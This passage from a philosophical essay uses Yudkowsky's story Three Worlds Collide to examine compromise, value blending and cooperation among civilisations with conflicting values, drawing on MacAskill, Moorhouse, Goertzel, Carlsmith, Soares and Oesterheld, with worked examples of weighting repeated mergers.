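Compromises that require little of each party also satisfy desires better than objections. Humans need only a few galaxies to live in, but giving them a few galaxies where no child suffers wouldn't satisfy their wish that no child suffer anywhere.

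Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether trade could lead to a future close to the best possible even if most people aren't aiming for it. A minority with the right values might offer everyone else what they care about most and get nearly everything it wants in return. Such trade works best when people want different things or are easily satisfied. It works badly if a few people hold all the power, since the minority may then be left out of the bargaining.

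Threats are another serious problem in their analysis, because people might deliberately create what others hate in order to extract concessions. Even rare threats could do great damage. Suppose people use 2 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way is twenty times as bad as an ordinary unit is good. The total value of the future then falls from 1 to 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. Even if compromise requires only small concessions, the world might therefore lose much more from failed bargaining than from the concessions themselves.

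A compromise can also combine what the parties want into something new, instead of giving each a share or a reduced version of what it wants. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Joel Pitt proposed this kind of compromise in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). Yudkowsky had earlier suggested *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Goertzel and Pitt's *coherent blended volition* would leave more of this work to people, who would discuss their differences with the help of technology. The result would combine the most important parts of each view into a new, harmonious whole rather than average them, and the people themselves would judge whether it had succeeded. A houseboat is a blend in this sense rather than a midpoint between a house and a boat, and it might delight both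 someone who wanted to live indoors and someone who wanted to live on the water.

The three species could look for a compromise that preserves what each of them cares about. For example, every Babyeater parent might give her child to strangers, raise a stranger's child instead, and never find out what became of her own. She would still have to overcome her love for the sake of the tribe, and nobody would favour their own young, but no child would die. This seems to preserve more of the practice's purpose than eating infants that were never aware, though the Babyeaters might disagree, since their word for *good* means eating children. The Superhappies would also dislike the parents' grief.

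The advantage of Goertzel and Pitt's proposal is that the Babyeaters would get to say whether they recognised themselves in the blend. In the story, the Superhappies design the blend on their own and reject the Babyeaters' verdict on it. However, the proposal gives no procedure for finding a good blend, and for some conflicts a good blend may not exist.

### Respecting values without adopting them

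In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues that decent people give some weight to what others want, just because others want it. They wouldn't kill the owner of a garage full of paperclips to make better use of the garage. He imagines a growing sect of law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips, and thinks that a liberal society should let them do so, just as it lets people collect stamps. He also thinks it would be good to help such people on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice.

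Respecting someone's values doesn't mean adopting them, and Carlsmith particularly warns against adopting values that are evil and not just pointless. He also notes that Yudkowsky gave the humans in *Three Worlds Collide* an unusually good reason to interfere. The Babyeaters kill conscious children, which liberal societies already think is well beyond a parent's rights. The crew would have had much less reason to interfere with a species that only made paperclips.

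On this view, the humans and Superhappies could stop the killing and should otherwise leave Babyeater culture as intact as they can. The changed life cycle may be defensible on those grounds, but curing adult Babyeaters of embarrassment or changing humans so that they eat infants would be much harder to defend.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, reaches a similar conclusion, though he starts out less trusting. In 2022 he guessed that a future run by a random alien species would be much better than an empty universe but much worse than one run by humans, assuming each species acted on values it had thought through carefully. He would still like to meet aliens, even though humans would have to share the stars with them, and he thinks much of the value might come from how the two civilisations deal with each other.

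He is firm that humans shouldn't weaken their own values to get along with others. In his example, ant-people are about to wipe out a gentler species, the Fuzzies, on a planet in the ant-people's territory. He thinks humans should trade for the Fuzzies' safety, since war is wasteful, but shouldn't give up some of their compassion for the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ant-people. This is a good reason to prefer trade to value merging when a value protects a third party. If humans cared only half as much about Babyeater children, the adults might be easier to deal with, but the children would be no better off.

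Carlsmith's first essay points out that humans' values also differ from one another, which is a problem for anyone who, like Soares, expects aliens' values to lose most of what matters. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy for people to spend their lives in machines that simulate wonderful experiences, an outcome Yudkowsky lists among the ways to ruin the future. Utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible read the same blogs as utilitarians who want only to end suffering, yet their ideal universes have nothing in common. If a small difference is enough to make a future worthless, most humans' ideal futures may be worthless to most other humans. Carlsmith thinks nobody has properly defended the convenient assumption that people would come to agree if they all thought for long enough.

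The Lord Pilot and Akon already disagree about what makes life worth living, yet neither regards the other as an alien, even though the Lord Pilot speaks as if there were one human form of life and the Superhappies were about to destroy it. It seems much more likely that human values can survive some variation than that the crew never shared them. If so, those values might also survive the loss of embarrassment. It doesn't follow that they would survive every change on the Lady 3rd's list, or that anyone may impose those changes.

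Some readers thought that the altered humans would be better off, or at least that the loss was small. One commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* cared whether sentient beings got hurt, but not whether anyone made art. Another thought that humans should accept a few fairly minor modifications if this would end the suffering of the Babyeater children. A third went further and wondered whether humanity should talk the Superhappies out of compromising and let them make everybody super happy. This is logical if happiness is all that matters, because every concession to human complexity or Babyeater tradition would reduce total happiness.

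All The Tropes suggests that Yudkowsky may have meant to show that preferences don't have to be simple, and argues that he undermined this by giving the Superhappies such full lives. Their lives do seem to contain more of value than the nearly worthless future that *Value Is Fragile* predicts for minds without human values. This is weak evidence against the strongest version of that essay's claim, since Yudkowsky invented the Superhappies and could give them whatever he liked.

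Other readers valued things that a happier life wouldn't replace. One thought that people's sense of who they are matters far more than total utility. Another argued that if everyone in the world wore blue jeans, drank Coke and listened to rock and roll, their grandchildren would enjoy life less, even if they still loved all three, because new ideas come from different people wanting different things. This is a good objection even for someone who likes every part of the blend. Three species with "great common ground" might live together comfortably but have less and less to show one another.

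### One merger after another

Suppose the blend is acceptable and the Superhappies then keep meeting new species, as one 2009 reader imagined. After five mergers, the blend includes six species. If every newcomer gets half the weight, the six shares are very uneven.

| | Each of the two founders | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each newcomer gets half** | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
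| **All six count equally** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If a founder merged with five species that all wanted the same change, the blend would be 31/32 of the way towards it under the first rule and 5/6 of the way under the second. If the species wanted opposite things, their influences would partly cancel out.

Fragility makes this worse. If each of a founder's ten components survived at 1/32 of its former level, the product rule would give a value of about 10⁻¹⁵; at 1/6, it would give about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. A founder that instead ran 1/32 of the combined territory entirely by its own values would still get about 0.03 of the value it could have had from the whole.

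Mergers also bring in resources, so a smaller share needn't mean a loss. Suppose each species contributes one unit of territory. With equal shares, every founder ends up with a sixth of six units, which is what it started with, plus any gains from cooperating. If each newcomer gets half, each founder ends up with 6/32 of a unit, or about 0.19. A founder that foresaw this would refuse the second merger, where it would exchange half of two units for a quarter of three. To break even, it would need the merger to make everything a third more productive.

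Under this rule, a species can also gain influence by splitting up. One reader suggested returning to Earth and destroying its star, which would kill anyone nearby and scatter the survivors across separate starline networks. The Superhappies would track down each pocket of survivors and offer it a fair compromise, and each compromise would make the merged whole more human. If each pocket got half the weight, humans would have three quarters of the total after two pockets and 31/32 after five. The plan fails if a merged group keeps the combined weight of its members, because five pockets together would then count for no more than one undivided humanity.

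Oesterheld's proposal avoids the problem of order by having everyone adopt the same weighted sum from the start. His argument begins with a game in which twenty people who think alike each make one choice without talking. A player who cooperates gives every other player $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Each player gets $5 if they all defect and $38 if they all cooperate. Oesterheld thinks they should cooperate, because each player's choice is evidence about what the other nineteen will do.

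In his example of cooperation between distant civilisations, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a place where little suffering remains. She can do 1 unit of good by her own values or 100 units by the values of distant strangers who care about art, science and happiness. If she helps the strangers, art lovers in her position elsewhere are more likely to relieve the suffering around them. She doesn't need to know who will return the favour, and the strangers she helps may be unable to.

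Oesterheld would set the weights so that every cooperator gains equally, which may require unequal weights if some values are harder to satisfy. Latecomers get no extra weight, so if five equally weighted cooperators learn of a sixth value system, each one's share falls from a fifth to a sixth, whereas the halving rule would have cut it in half. However, the cooperators have to guess the values of civilisations they will never observe, and a wrong guess could lead everyone to spend resources on something nobody wants.

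The cooperators also keep their own reasons for acting. The woman in the example makes art because she still wants less suffering in the universe, and nobody has to teach her to enjoy it. The sum includes her original values unchanged, so this is closer to dividing the universe than to blending its inhabitants' values.

Babyeaters who reasoned this way would weigh their own wishes against the objections of all civilisations like the humans and the Superhappies, and might voluntarily give up eating sentient children if those objections were common and strong enough. They could still believe they had given up the best thing in life. If Oesterheld is right, a civilisation beyond their reach that finds the idea disgusting might be eating its own unaware infants for the Babyeaters' sake.
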